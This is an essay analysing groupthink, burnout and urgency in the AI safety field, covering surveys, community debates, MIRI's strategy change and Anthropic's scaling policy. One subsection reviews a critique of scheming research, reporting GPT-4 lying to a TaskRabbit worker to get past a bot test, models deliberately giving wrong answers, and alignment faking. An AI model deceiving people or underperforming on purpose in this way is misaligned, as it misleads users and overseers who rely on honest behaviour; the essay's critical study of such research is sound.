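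Personal accounts agree with this. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* draws on a summer at Constellation, a workplace that many AI safety organisations share. The writer saw a fair amount of burnout there and heard similar worries from others. One LessWrong commenter described an acquaintance who meant to work on alignment, took on far too much at college because he thought everyone might die, and had a breakdown.

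Distress among safety researchers need not come from fear of extinction. A commenter on Greenberg's figures used a language model to collect comparisons with early-career academics. In those studies, 42% of academics had frequent impostor feelings, about a quarter had symptoms of depression, and 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health. The questions and samples differ, so the numbers do not show which group is worse off, but they do show that young people in competitive research jobs can be miserable without thinking that the world is about to end. Many careers in AI safety begin with a series of short fellowships and grants, which give people ordinary reasons to worry.

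The survey results fit the low self-esteem in Janis's model better than the external threat. Only 22% of respondents reported fear of death and 29% hopelessness or depression. Impostor feelings and guilt, which are closer to a loss of self-esteem, were about twice as common. Turner and colleagues also used their camera to threaten self-esteem. If stress pushes safety teams to agree, the fear of being inadequate may matter more than the fear of extinction.

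The alignment researchers in the 2024 survey scored higher than the general population in neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel negative emotions. Berg and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may be part of what draws people to AI safety. Some of the strain these researchers report may therefore predate their work in the field.

Kokotajlo's relief is some evidence that timelines affect how people feel. But in the same discussion another participant wrote that he had worked about as hard as he could since 2015, and would do much the same if his timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by fifteen. When he had been depressed or burnt out, he blamed his surroundings and his own mistakes more than his forecasts. Two people's accounts can't show whether shorter forecasts make people more anxious. Someone would have to follow the same researchers for several years as their forecasts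 changed.

None of the surveys described here measured the stress of making decisions, which Janis and Mann wrote about. A burnt-out engineer may have no strategic choices to make, and a director choosing between two bad plans may sleep well but still avoid thinking about either.

### People who left

Some of the most vivid statements of fear have come from people leaving AI companies. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced his departure in January 2025 and wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. He wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family or need his retirement savings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, he left before his shares in the company had vested.

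Giving up money to leave a company is good evidence of sincerity, and it hardly suggests groupthink, because the person who leaves has refused to go along with the group. The effect on the colleagues who stay may be more worrying. If the people with the strongest doubts about the company's strategy leave one by one, the remaining team will come to agree without anyone having changed their mind or kept quiet.

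Statements like these come mainly from the people who are most alarmed. Employees who think the danger is modest, or who leave for a better salary, have little reason to write an open letter, and reporters have little reason to interview them. Forecasts of short timelines also spread more easily than forecasts of long ones. Without a count of everyone who left and why, nobody can tell how many former colleagues agree with Adler and Coxon.

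*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collected public estimates of P(doom) that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, and they come from people who chose to announce a number. The summit's median of 25% is a better guide than the extremes to what a typical leader in the field thinks.

### Who fits Janis's description

Janis's condition combines great danger with little hope of a better plan. Most AI researchers perceive a threat only in theory, and they expected AGI to be decades away when Grace surveyed them. Academics in particular may feel pressure to share their colleagues' scepticism, but fear of catastrophe does not seem to be the reason.

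Safety leaders believe the danger is serious, but as a group they have not lost hope of finding a better plan. They still disagree about how well alignment is going, and their median forecast leaves time to look for alternatives. Only a minority come close to the popular picture of doom. Nine of the 59 summit attendees put the chance of catastrophe at 70% or more, and about 13 gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about two people would hold both, and the weak correlation suggests only slightly more. Even the people who hold both might still be searching hard for a better plan.

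Individual safety teams at the leading companies are better candidates. Their colleagues tend to expect AGI soon, the employer favours some plans over others, and the most worried members can leave. This is a guess from their circumstances, because none of the surveys has separate results for such teams. Asking members for another P(doom) would help little compared with asking each of them privately what alternative to the team's plan they would investigate if they had a year, and whether they had ever suggested it to the head of the team.

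## How a sense of emergency spreads and changes working habits

A safety team could come to share a sense of emergency in two ways. People who already feel the danger strongly may be more likely to join and gain influence, or people who arrive calm may pick up the feeling from their colleagues. Only in the second case do group members influence one another, as Janis described, but a newcomer would find an alarmed team in both.

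### Who joins and who sets the tone

Selection can make a field much more alarmed than the people it draws from, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people learn about AI risk and 100 of them feel it as an emergency. If half of those 100 go to work in the field, but only one in 20 of the rest do, the field gains 50 alarmed people and 45 calm ones. If the alarmed people also each write twice as much as the calm ones, they produce about 69% of what the next newcomer reads.

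Some insiders think that emergencies attract people for reasons other than the evidence. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), a post on LessWrong, Anna Salamon guessed that some people take up AI risk in the hope that it will help them shed stale habits and find out what they care about. A reader who reviewed the post admitted to liking situations, such as fighting a fire, in which every move is forced and there are no awkward choices to make. Michael "Valentine" Smith, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills in the same circles, writes on his LessWrong profile that he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". These personal accounts come from people who noticed the attraction in themselves and chose to mention it, so they cannot show how common it is.

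Selection continues after people join. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that applications to MATS, a leading training programme for alignment researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years, which gives the people who choose among the applicants a great deal of influence. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his own research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. Writers who want to join the Alignment Forum must earn the trust of its existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

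Gatekeepers like these could favour alarmed people without meaning to. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years may be more willing to move to Berkeley or spend every evening writing posts. Burnout could have the opposite effect if the most alarmed people leave first. To measure selection, a training programme could ask all its applicants, including those it rejects, how urgent they think the problem is, and ask them again two years later.

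### Why emergencies get repeated

Salamon moved a section of her post, on how emergencies spread, to the comments, warning that it was less well supported than the rest. She argued that people pass on urgent messages partly because the messages are urgent. A message that tells people to drop what they are doing and alert their friends gives them a reason to repeat it, as a chain letter does. She added that people make worse decisions when rushed, so a weak argument can spread widely if it leaves people too frightened to examine it.

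If she is right, the number of people who repeat a warning is poor evidence that it is true. She advised asking whether a claim came from people who had thought about it slowly or from people who passed it on in alarm. She would treat any message that demands a particular sacrifice much like a request for money. She did not conclude that the emergencies were false, and thought only the evidence about each one could settle that. She also pointed out that "this is in a bad way" is more likely to be true than "this is in a bad way, and you should exhaust yourself doing what I suggest". So a researcher can accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt the plan that comes with the warning.

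Salamon based this on what she had seen on Twitter and heard from taxi drivers, mostly about subjects other than AI. On LessWrong, by contrast, people often spend months arguing over the details of long forecasts. Urgency probably distorts the forecasts less than the summaries that reach everyone else.

*AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's scenario, shows how this can happen. Its website has elaborate animations, and someone made a video about it, but the authors gave their median forecasts for AGI, which were somewhat later than 2027, in a footnote on the front page. Valentine had been part of the community since 2011, and almost everything he heard was worry about the next few years. He learned only in mid-2025, from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that most people Habryka knew with short timelines were thinking of the 2030s. The alignment researchers in the 2024 survey had misjudged their colleagues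 in the same way.

Habryka agreed that forecasts of very short timelines get more than their share of attention, and partly defended this. If AGI might come in two years, governments have to act now, but they can respond later to a warning about 2045. Another participant objected that the attention a forecast gets for being frightening is unlikely to match the attention it deserves. Readers should first correct for the effect of fear, then decide how much extra weight a short timeline merits. This seems right, because the case for extra weight depends on where work would do the most good, not on how widely a forecast spreads. Habryka said he would like to help produce equally polished scenarios with longer timelines.

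### What an emergency should change

Various people had told Salamon that they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She offered two principles for deciding when that makes sense.

Whether people should give up sleep, exercise or leisure to work more depends partly on how much time they have, because doing so leaves them less able to work later. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to stay up, but someone with a year should sleep. It also depends on how well they understand what would help. A man who will lose his home unless he pays the mortgage knows what he needs, so he may be right to work long hours at a job that dulls his mind. People who do not know what would help should protect their general abilities even if time is short, because they cannot tell which ones they will need.

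Salamon would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI were two years away, or more than thirty, so she relied mainly on the second principle. She thought nobody had a good map of how to make AI safe, and that many people exhausting themselves on one path might therefore contribute as much by building their skills, even over five years. This resembles the earlier case for continuing to search when the current plan is unlikely to work. A campaigner who is sure that halting AI development is the remedy could accept both of Salamon's principles and still work through the night.

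Salamon also described how to tell a healthy response from a harmful one. Some people who come close to death drop their pointless obligations afterwards, and AI risk might have the same effect, leading people to look after themselves, study widely and try new things. People who are borrowing from the future live on stimulants, say they have no time for textbooks and lack the energy to take an interest in anything new. Many people had told her that AI safety or effective altruism had cost them the ability to have serious hobbies. Around 2008 she and some friends had discussed what they could hope for if they drew many people into the field. By 2022 the money available had met her highest hopes, but the people had less varied interests than she had wanted. Exhaustion could therefore narrow the range of ideas a field explores, even without any pressure to agree.

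Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, loved the post but thought that much advice of this kind makes the danger seem less real, because it links not worrying with words like "healthy" and "grounded" instead of arguing that the danger is small. He saw preventing a catastrophe as part of ordinary life, since parents who want to see their children go to college need the world to last that long. He added that some people ask too little of themselves and need to hear the opposite advice.

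Bensinger acknowledged that Salamon, unlike most writers of such advice, had given specific reasons. Salamon replied that around 2016 she had wanted a child but decided to wait, because she thought time was short and that she could help. She examined the decision carefully and asked friends to check her reasoning. She still fell into a kind of depression and found it difficult to care about anything, and at the time she could hardly see the connection to her decision. Bensinger said that this moved him towards her view about having children. It is only one case, but it suggests that people may not notice how a sacrifice is harming them.

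A comforting message can spread unexamined as easily as a frightening one. Salamon was uneasy about the praise for her post because she suspected that readers were endorsing it as a rallying cry against burnout without weighing its arguments.

### Valentine's 2028 test

In June 2025, Valentine proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as when he was writing, LessWrong readers should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance to sell a share if its price falls too far.

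Valentine suspected that fear was driving some of the forecasts. His father used to say that people who cannot face their own death turn plausible worries into the end of the world. In Valentine's variant, people carry distress from infancy, experience it as horror at the state of the world, and gather with others who confirm it. Their forecasts would then keep getting grimmer whatever AI did. He was not sure this was happening on LessWrong and cared more about the general pattern than the details. He also, in effect, applied Salamon's first principle to the whole movement. He thought the community had spent two decades trying to frighten people into action. This makes sense in a burning house, he wrote, but not in one that is sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay frightened for that long.

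Habryka estimated that something like 80% of forecasts would be unaffected by the arrival of January 2028. A rough calculation shows how little an observer could learn from that date. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the forecasts are sound and that fear produced them. If they are sound, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by January 2028; if not, it has a 2% chance. If AGI has not arrived by then, the observer should lower the probability that the forecasts are sound from 50% to only 45%. Now suppose the chances of AGI arriving by the end of 2037 are 75% if the forecasts are sound and 10% if not. If AGI has still not arrived by then, the probability that the forecasts are sound falls to 22%.

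Others pointed out that a delay would be some evidence about when AGI will come but very little about how dangerous it will be. Valentine also expected the situation to seem more and more dire without a catastrophe, but people would see the same thing in the years before a real one, so setting a later date for his test would not fix it. One commenter thought he had the policy backwards, since people who expect the danger to grow should rest now and work hardest near the end.

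Valentine conceded that he had misjudged what people were predicting, but he asked what else anyone could observe by 2028 that would make them pause. He said a claim nobody could check for at least a decade began to sound like astrology. His complaint is reasonable, and people who expect AGI in 2035 could state now what they expect to see in 2028, as some of his critics did.

The other main objection came from a reader who found the trauma theory too close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. AI could be dangerous even if everyone who said so had been traumatized in infancy. Valentine replied that he had not meant to refute the arguments. A man can have a panic attack in a building that really is on fire, and proof of the fire would not show that he is calm. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats the panic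 as a reason to doubt the fire. Valentine came close to doing so when he guessed that people were exaggerating the danger, because his theory explains why they might exaggerate but is no evidence that they do. Another commenter noted that leading AI researchers from outside the community had signed a public warning about extinction, which makes it harder to explain the fear by the psychology of one group.

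Two participants suggested tests that could be run before 2028. One proposed comparing how much attention topics receive with how much they matter strategically. This participant thought that timelines matter more to people's emotions than to strategy, and that the reverse is true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The participant had the impression that most people in AI safety favour the emotionally gripping topics, but nobody had counted. An interest in timelines is also weak evidence of fear, because the deadline can determine whether a team should look for another plan. The other participant suggested giving people a standard mood questionnaire to see whether they feel worse once they become convinced of the danger. This would show whether the belief causes distress, but not whether distress distorts forecasts.

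### Skipping peer review

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about long hours. One defended working up to 70 hours a week if it feels good, and another claimed that output suffers after 40 hours. A third thought the research was too weak to outweigh a person's own experience.

Peer review, in which outside experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is an obvious step for hurried researchers to skip. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expected AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in his field is like three years elsewhere.

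A three-month peer review takes up an eighth of the time left for someone who expects AGI in two years, but only a sixtieth for someone who expects it in fifteen. Urgency is a good reason to publish before review, but a poor reason never to submit, because authors can post a preprint, a version that nobody has reviewed, on the day they submit the paper and keep working while they wait.

Machine-learning researchers have reasons to treat peer review as an afterthought whether or not they worry about extinction from AI. Most post preprints because they want to publish before a competitor does, and their colleagues have usually seen a conference's biggest papers on Twitter before the conference opens. The reviewing is also often bad. Overworked academics do it unpaid, and so many have used ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice.

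In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to. Only being busy might reflect urgency. The first reason is more worrying, because it describes the insulation that McCauley found among the best predictors of groupthink, and because close colleagues are the least likely readers to question an assumption they share.

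In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly, which does not suggest closed-mindedness. Navaie blames the general incentives of AI research, which reward novelty and rapid publication. He did not code ordinary AI papers for comparison, so the pilot cannot show whether alignment research is worse than other AI research.

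### Scheming and the chimpanzees

Worry could also affect how researchers interpret their results. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, take the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

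A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised chimpanzees like her almost as their children noted down the most impressive things the animals did. Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would one day interpret for wild apes, but he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers systematically and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his findings, funding for this kind of research disappeared.

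Summerfield and colleagues found some of the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and lied to him so that he would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, which may show only that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also objected to describing models as if they had human intentions. But they credited the field with releasing its code and data, and praised the control condition in an Anthropic study of whether models fake good behavior. Their criticisms apply only to studies available by July 2025.

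They suggested that worried researchers may over-interpret signs of rogue behavior, and that the risk of groupthink is greater because a small, close-knit set of authors who expect AGI soon wrote most of the papers. They did not test this explanation. The case of the ape researchers does not support the part about worry, because they were not afraid of chimpanzees or racing a deadline. They were fond of their animals and hoped for fame, so a close group with an exciting hypothesis can evidently fool itself without any sense of emergency.

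Summerfield and colleagues answered in advance two objections that help to separate speed from urgency. The first is that AI models improve every few months, so a study with every possible control might be out of date before it was published. They accepted that this sometimes justifies a quick report but thought the field had gone too far. Anyone who tests new models faces this problem, even if they only test spelling. When Apollo Research published early results on whether a model could tell it was being tested, it warned that the analysis was less rigorous than a published paper. Later writers can leave out such a warning, just as people who discussed *AI 2027* often overlooked its footnote.

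The second objection is that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept looser evidence for it. This argument depends on the high stakes, so it would not apply to research on machine translation. Summerfield and colleagues answered that adjusting one's assessment of evidence to the importance of the outcome can lead to groupthink and confirmation bias. Researchers can still act early without loosening their standards of evidence. One who sees a 5% chance that a model is scheming can recommend strict precautions and still report the figure as 5%.

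## Pessimism about alignment and the search for alternatives

Janis expected a frightened group to stop searching for alternatives if its members had little hope of improving on the leader's plan. AI safety has no single leader, so the prediction depends on whom a researcher treats as one. If an AI company employee, a researcher living on grants and a follower of an admired writer all lost hope of a better plan, they would behave differently from one another.

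### Whose plan?

The managers of an AI company plan to build powerful systems and make them as safe as they can. If a member of the safety team doubts that this will work but cannot think of anything better, Janis's theory predicts that she will defend the plan. She will refine it, praise its successes and stop asking whether the company should build the systems at all. A colleague who thinks governments could halt AI development has not lost hope of a better option, and he is more likely to argue or resign.

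A funder seldom has a single plan, but it prefers some kinds of project. A researcher who depends on its grants may have a better idea but no hope that anyone will fund it. He would probably apply for something the funder likes and mention the other idea only to friends. His behavior is closer to that of the members McCauley described who went along with the Vietnam decisions without being persuaded. If a new funder appeared, researchers would quickly propose such ideas.

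An influential writer may favour no plan, because he expects them all to fail. His readers agree with him by finding the flaw in each new proposal. They could stop searching for alternatives without having a favoured option to talk up, and Janis's theory hardly covers this case.

### Dying with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close to being such a writer. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and later founded LessWrong. On 1 April 2022 he announced in the title of a LessWrong post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but Jeffrey Ladish (2022) wrote in his reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, that he had heard Yudkowsky make basically the same claims on other days.

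Yudkowsky thought that humanity would not solve alignment and had almost no chance of surviving. He worried that people would lose the will to work, since doubling a chance close to zero leaves it close to zero. So he suggested aiming to help humanity die with a little more dignity, which he defined in terms of the odds of survival, the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A project that doubles the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%.

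When each plan's effect on the chance of survival is known, the plan that earns more dignity is also the one that makes survival more likely, so measuring progress in dignity changes only how the work feels. With gambles, it can also change which plan looks better. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a risky scheme is equally likely to raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.01%. On average, the scheme makes survival about five times as likely. But success would earn about 3.5 bits of dignity and failure would lose about 6.7, so someone who averaged bits would reject it. This fits Yudkowsky's belief that desperate schemes usually do harm, but it could also lead people to reject a gamble worth taking.

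The post reads in places like a warning against defensive avoidance. Yudkowsky objected to people who say that a scheme must work because everyone is dead otherwise, and then plan as though it will. Janis and Mann would call this talking up the favoured option. Yudkowsky thought such people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being real.

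Yudkowsky's account of himself shows more sign of withdrawal. He wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. This may be delay, or a sensible choice for a tired man who thinks his effort now matters less.

His pessimism also depends on time. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting catastrophe that he published two months later, he did not claim that alignment would be impossible for human scientists with 100 years and unlimited attempts. Karl, the imaginary researcher with two years and no hope, was hard to place in Janis and Mann's terms because he might start searching again if he had longer. Yudkowsky is easier to place, since he is nearer to someone who has run out of time than to someone who believes no better plan exists. The obvious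 response for such a person is to look for more time.

### Looking for outs

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but thought the phrase would make people give up. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, known as "outs", could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs for AI, so for him playing to them meant spending most of his time looking for alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that would slow a race.

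Commenters pointed out that a Magic player can list the cards left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so someone pursuing one of them may unknowingly ruin several others. One commenter imagined a hundred people each pursuing their own out, often at cross-purposes. Another noted that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that works, so the idea could be harmful even if it drove only a few readers to extremes. Ladish thought this was a fair concern but worried more that people were not trying to come up with good plans at all. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their motivation.

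This supports the prediction about an influential writer, but it is a single second-hand report, and Ladish said he did not know how large the effect was. A reader of the original post described the opposite reaction, saying that realising nobody knew what to do had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Yudkowsky about both the odds of success and the right attitude. He argued in *Success without dignity* that events could still go many ways, that luck might be enough, and that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation. This view makes people more likely to work, but not necessarily to look for a different plan. If the present approach might succeed with a little luck, improving it may seem a better use of time than replacing it.

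### From research to policy

MIRI is a better test of how pessimism affects a group, because its staff had a leader, a favoured plan and a long record. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, described that record in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The founders originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a large programme of engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and the staff spent the next two years looking for other plans.

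In 2023 MIRI chose policy and communication. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means to halt it later. Bourgon said MIRI did so because hope of a technical solution in time had fallen and the public had reacted to warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and at a US Senate forum Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked those present for their P(doom). Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed less likely to.

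This is low hope of a better plan in almost exactly Janis's sense, yet the group did little that he would have predicted. It had declared its main project a failure. It had considered alternatives, including Soares's proposal to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to cleverer successors. It also published a staff member's disagreement alongside the new strategy. The staff member thought that MIRI's strength was research, that technical work could support regulation, and that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more in the next few years than hoping for new laws. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, so they also had time to search for a better plan.

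MIRI made a decision and publicly took on an unfamiliar job, so "passing on responsibility" is a poor description of turning to governments or to smarter successors.

There are better reasons for doubt. The account is MIRI's own, and an organisation that has changed course will naturally describe the change as careful. Bourgon wrote that most of the alignment field was either working on something other than the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. If everyone at MIRI started from that judgement, the staff could have searched for two years and still rejected most of the field's ideas with little examination. He also described the staff as sharing "a loose set of intuitions" about the problem, and similarity among members is one of McCauley's best predictors of groupthink. The dissent shows that a member could object, but it did not change the strategy.

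Some readers of the announcement worried about its effect on others. One expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to put people off technical research, in which case its careful change of mind could still lead others to stop searching. MIRI itself has shown no sign yet of stopping. It was keeping to the new strategy at the end of 2024, according to *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update*. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a representative told a potential donor that the next projects would be unlike anything MIRI had tried before.

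### If others will build it anyway

People who work on safety at an AI company often defend their choice as the least bad one available. They may fear powerful AI and still help to build it, because others will build it anyway. The argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever safety-minded people do.
2. If they stay out, less careful developers will set the pace.
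3. A careful developer among the leaders can make the outcome safer.
4. Its presence does not add more danger, for instance by speeding up the race, than its care removes.
5. Nothing else these people could do would reduce the danger more.

Anthropic's leaders state the first three openly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrival of such AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He described the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which it would show that a careful company can succeed and so push its rivals to compete on safety. But he now also wanted the industry to slow down.

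The second premise has become company policy. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer could no longer do its safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

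Under its policy, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that can replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Suppose two companies are a month apart, both follow this policy, neither can contain the risk, and both would rather stop. Neither has a clear lead or a rival with strong safety measures, so neither has promised to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but each company's best reason to continue would be that the other might not stop.

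Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the first premise. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because profit drives the development of technology and regulation can change what is profitable. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present race is inevitable. It is weaker as advice to a single company in a country without such regulation, because that company would still face competition from its rivals.

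Events after Amodei's September essay gave each side some evidence. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. So rivals do sometimes copy caution. But Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the American and Chinese leaders rejecting the call to slow down.

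Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, focuses on the third and fourth premises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that by racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, Anthropic induces others to join both races, and that it could set an example from second place. He also thinks the strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the danger to an acceptable level, which he says Amodei asserts without argument. If Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is, a careful company may get much the same result as a careless one.

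The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the careful company stays out, and its example and research would cut that by a fifth, to 24%. If the extra competition also leaves everyone less time and so raises the chance by a third, to 32%, the company has made things slightly worse. A 25% increase would be enough to cancel the 20% reduction. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people best placed to estimate them work for the companies.

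A developer is called careful by comparison with others, so a company that matches a careless rival's speed to avoid falling behind gives up some of what made its presence valuable.

### Is the argument a form of avoidance?

An argument may be sound even if people hold it to avoid discomfort, so the replies above do not settle whether stress contributes to people's belief in it. The comparison with defensive avoidance has to be based on how people at the company treat the plan.

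The argument resembles passing on responsibility, because it makes the outcome depend on what others do. Yet Amodei (2026) insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He can hold both views if powerful AI will arrive regardless but people can still influence how it arrives. In that case, the decision to found and run an AI company makes little difference, while the company's safety work matters enormously. This view may be true, but it is also convenient for someone who wants to feel at ease with both.

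Anthropic has talked up its plan less than the theory predicts. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which replaced the old policy, it admitted that some of its hopes had not come true. In the comments on an employee's personal post with the same title, a defender of the old approach said that people should now put less weight on that approach, because it had relied on governments turning such policies into law.

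The company revised how it builds, though, and kept its decision to build. McCauley found a similar split in the missile crisis, between a quick first decision and a careful second one. Anthropic's procedures follow that division. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, the company shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and outsiders review them. McCauley and Tetlock's results support safeguards of this sort. But these safeguards check whether the company is keeping to its policy and how risky its models are, not whether its staff would do more good elsewhere. In the policy's introduction, the company compares carrying on with pausing unilaterally, but an individual employee could also work for a regulator, an outside evaluator or a campaign.

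Fear is evidently not taboo at Anthropic. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, publicly agreed with his warning and put the chance of the catastrophe it described at above 10% within ten years. Trent, a hostile commentator, thinks such warnings are the company's best marketing. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Money and ambition could keep a company from discussing the decision to build even if nobody there were stressed, so the lack of discussion is weak evidence of stress.

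### Belief in belief

In a comment on *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon suspected that many people have only "belief in belief" about safety work, meaning that they believe they ought to believe various safety efforts help, but do not really expect them to. She thought the argument for worrying about the future is simple enough to be felt, while the argument that a particular strategy will work is longer and seldom felt. She added that some people's beliefs about how a job at a certain organisation helps with safety come partly from the social incentives of others, who need them to believe it.

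Suppose an engineer tells everyone that his work on monitoring AI systems will reduce the chance of a catastrophe. When his team's method fails an important test, he is not surprised, makes no new plans and keeps saying the same thing. He is sincere, and has no suppressed doubt that he could report. A survey would count him as hopeful. If there are many like him, the 2024 survey of alignment researchers overstated how hopeful the field is, and more people meet Janis's condition than the answers suggest.

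Salamon offered this as an impression, and the reverse is also possible. People in a circle that admires a pessimistic writer may believe that they ought to believe in doom. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that the idea of dying from AI felt as real to him as that of dying from a gunshot wound, but that he could not tell how far his beliefs were political in her sense. Introspection is evidently of limited use here. A better test would be to ask people beforehand what they expect a project to achieve by a certain date, and then see whether they change anything if the project falls short.

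### Pessimism as an excuse

In Turner and colleagues' third experiment, filmed groups that could blame distracting music for a failure made better decisions than filmed groups without that excuse. Expecting catastrophe might have the same effect. If nearly everyone thinks alignment will fail, people lose little face by proposing an odd idea that fails too. MIRI's staff called their own programme a failure and then discussed uploading human minds into computers. They might have found that discussion harder if their reputation had depended on success. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post reported more access to creativity after giving up the need to pretend that a plan would work.

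The comparison has limits. The students had a puzzle they could solve, whereas someone who thinks a problem is hopeless has an excuse for offering no idea as well as for offering a bad one. Pessimists may also be unforgiving of proposals they consider naive. Yudkowsky wrote that a scheme in an untested field that seems to have a 40% chance of working has, in practice, no chance. A young researcher who expects that response may keep her proposal to herself, even though nobody would blame her if it failed.

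A researcher who can say that nobody could have solved the alignment problem has less to lose by trying something strange. Engineers can also use pessimism to excuse harm, by saying that others would have built the system anyway, which gives them less reason to stop building it. Pessimism may therefore encourage new ideas in an independent institute and discourage awkward questions in a company, even if the people in both have the same P(doom).

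The two accounts of pessimism lead to different predictions:

| What an observer could check | If lost hope leads to avoidance | If pessimism works as an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual proposals from people who become more pessimistic | Fewer | More |
| Bad results from their own project | They explain them away or report them late | They report them early |
| Doubts told in private but not in meetings | More | Fewer |

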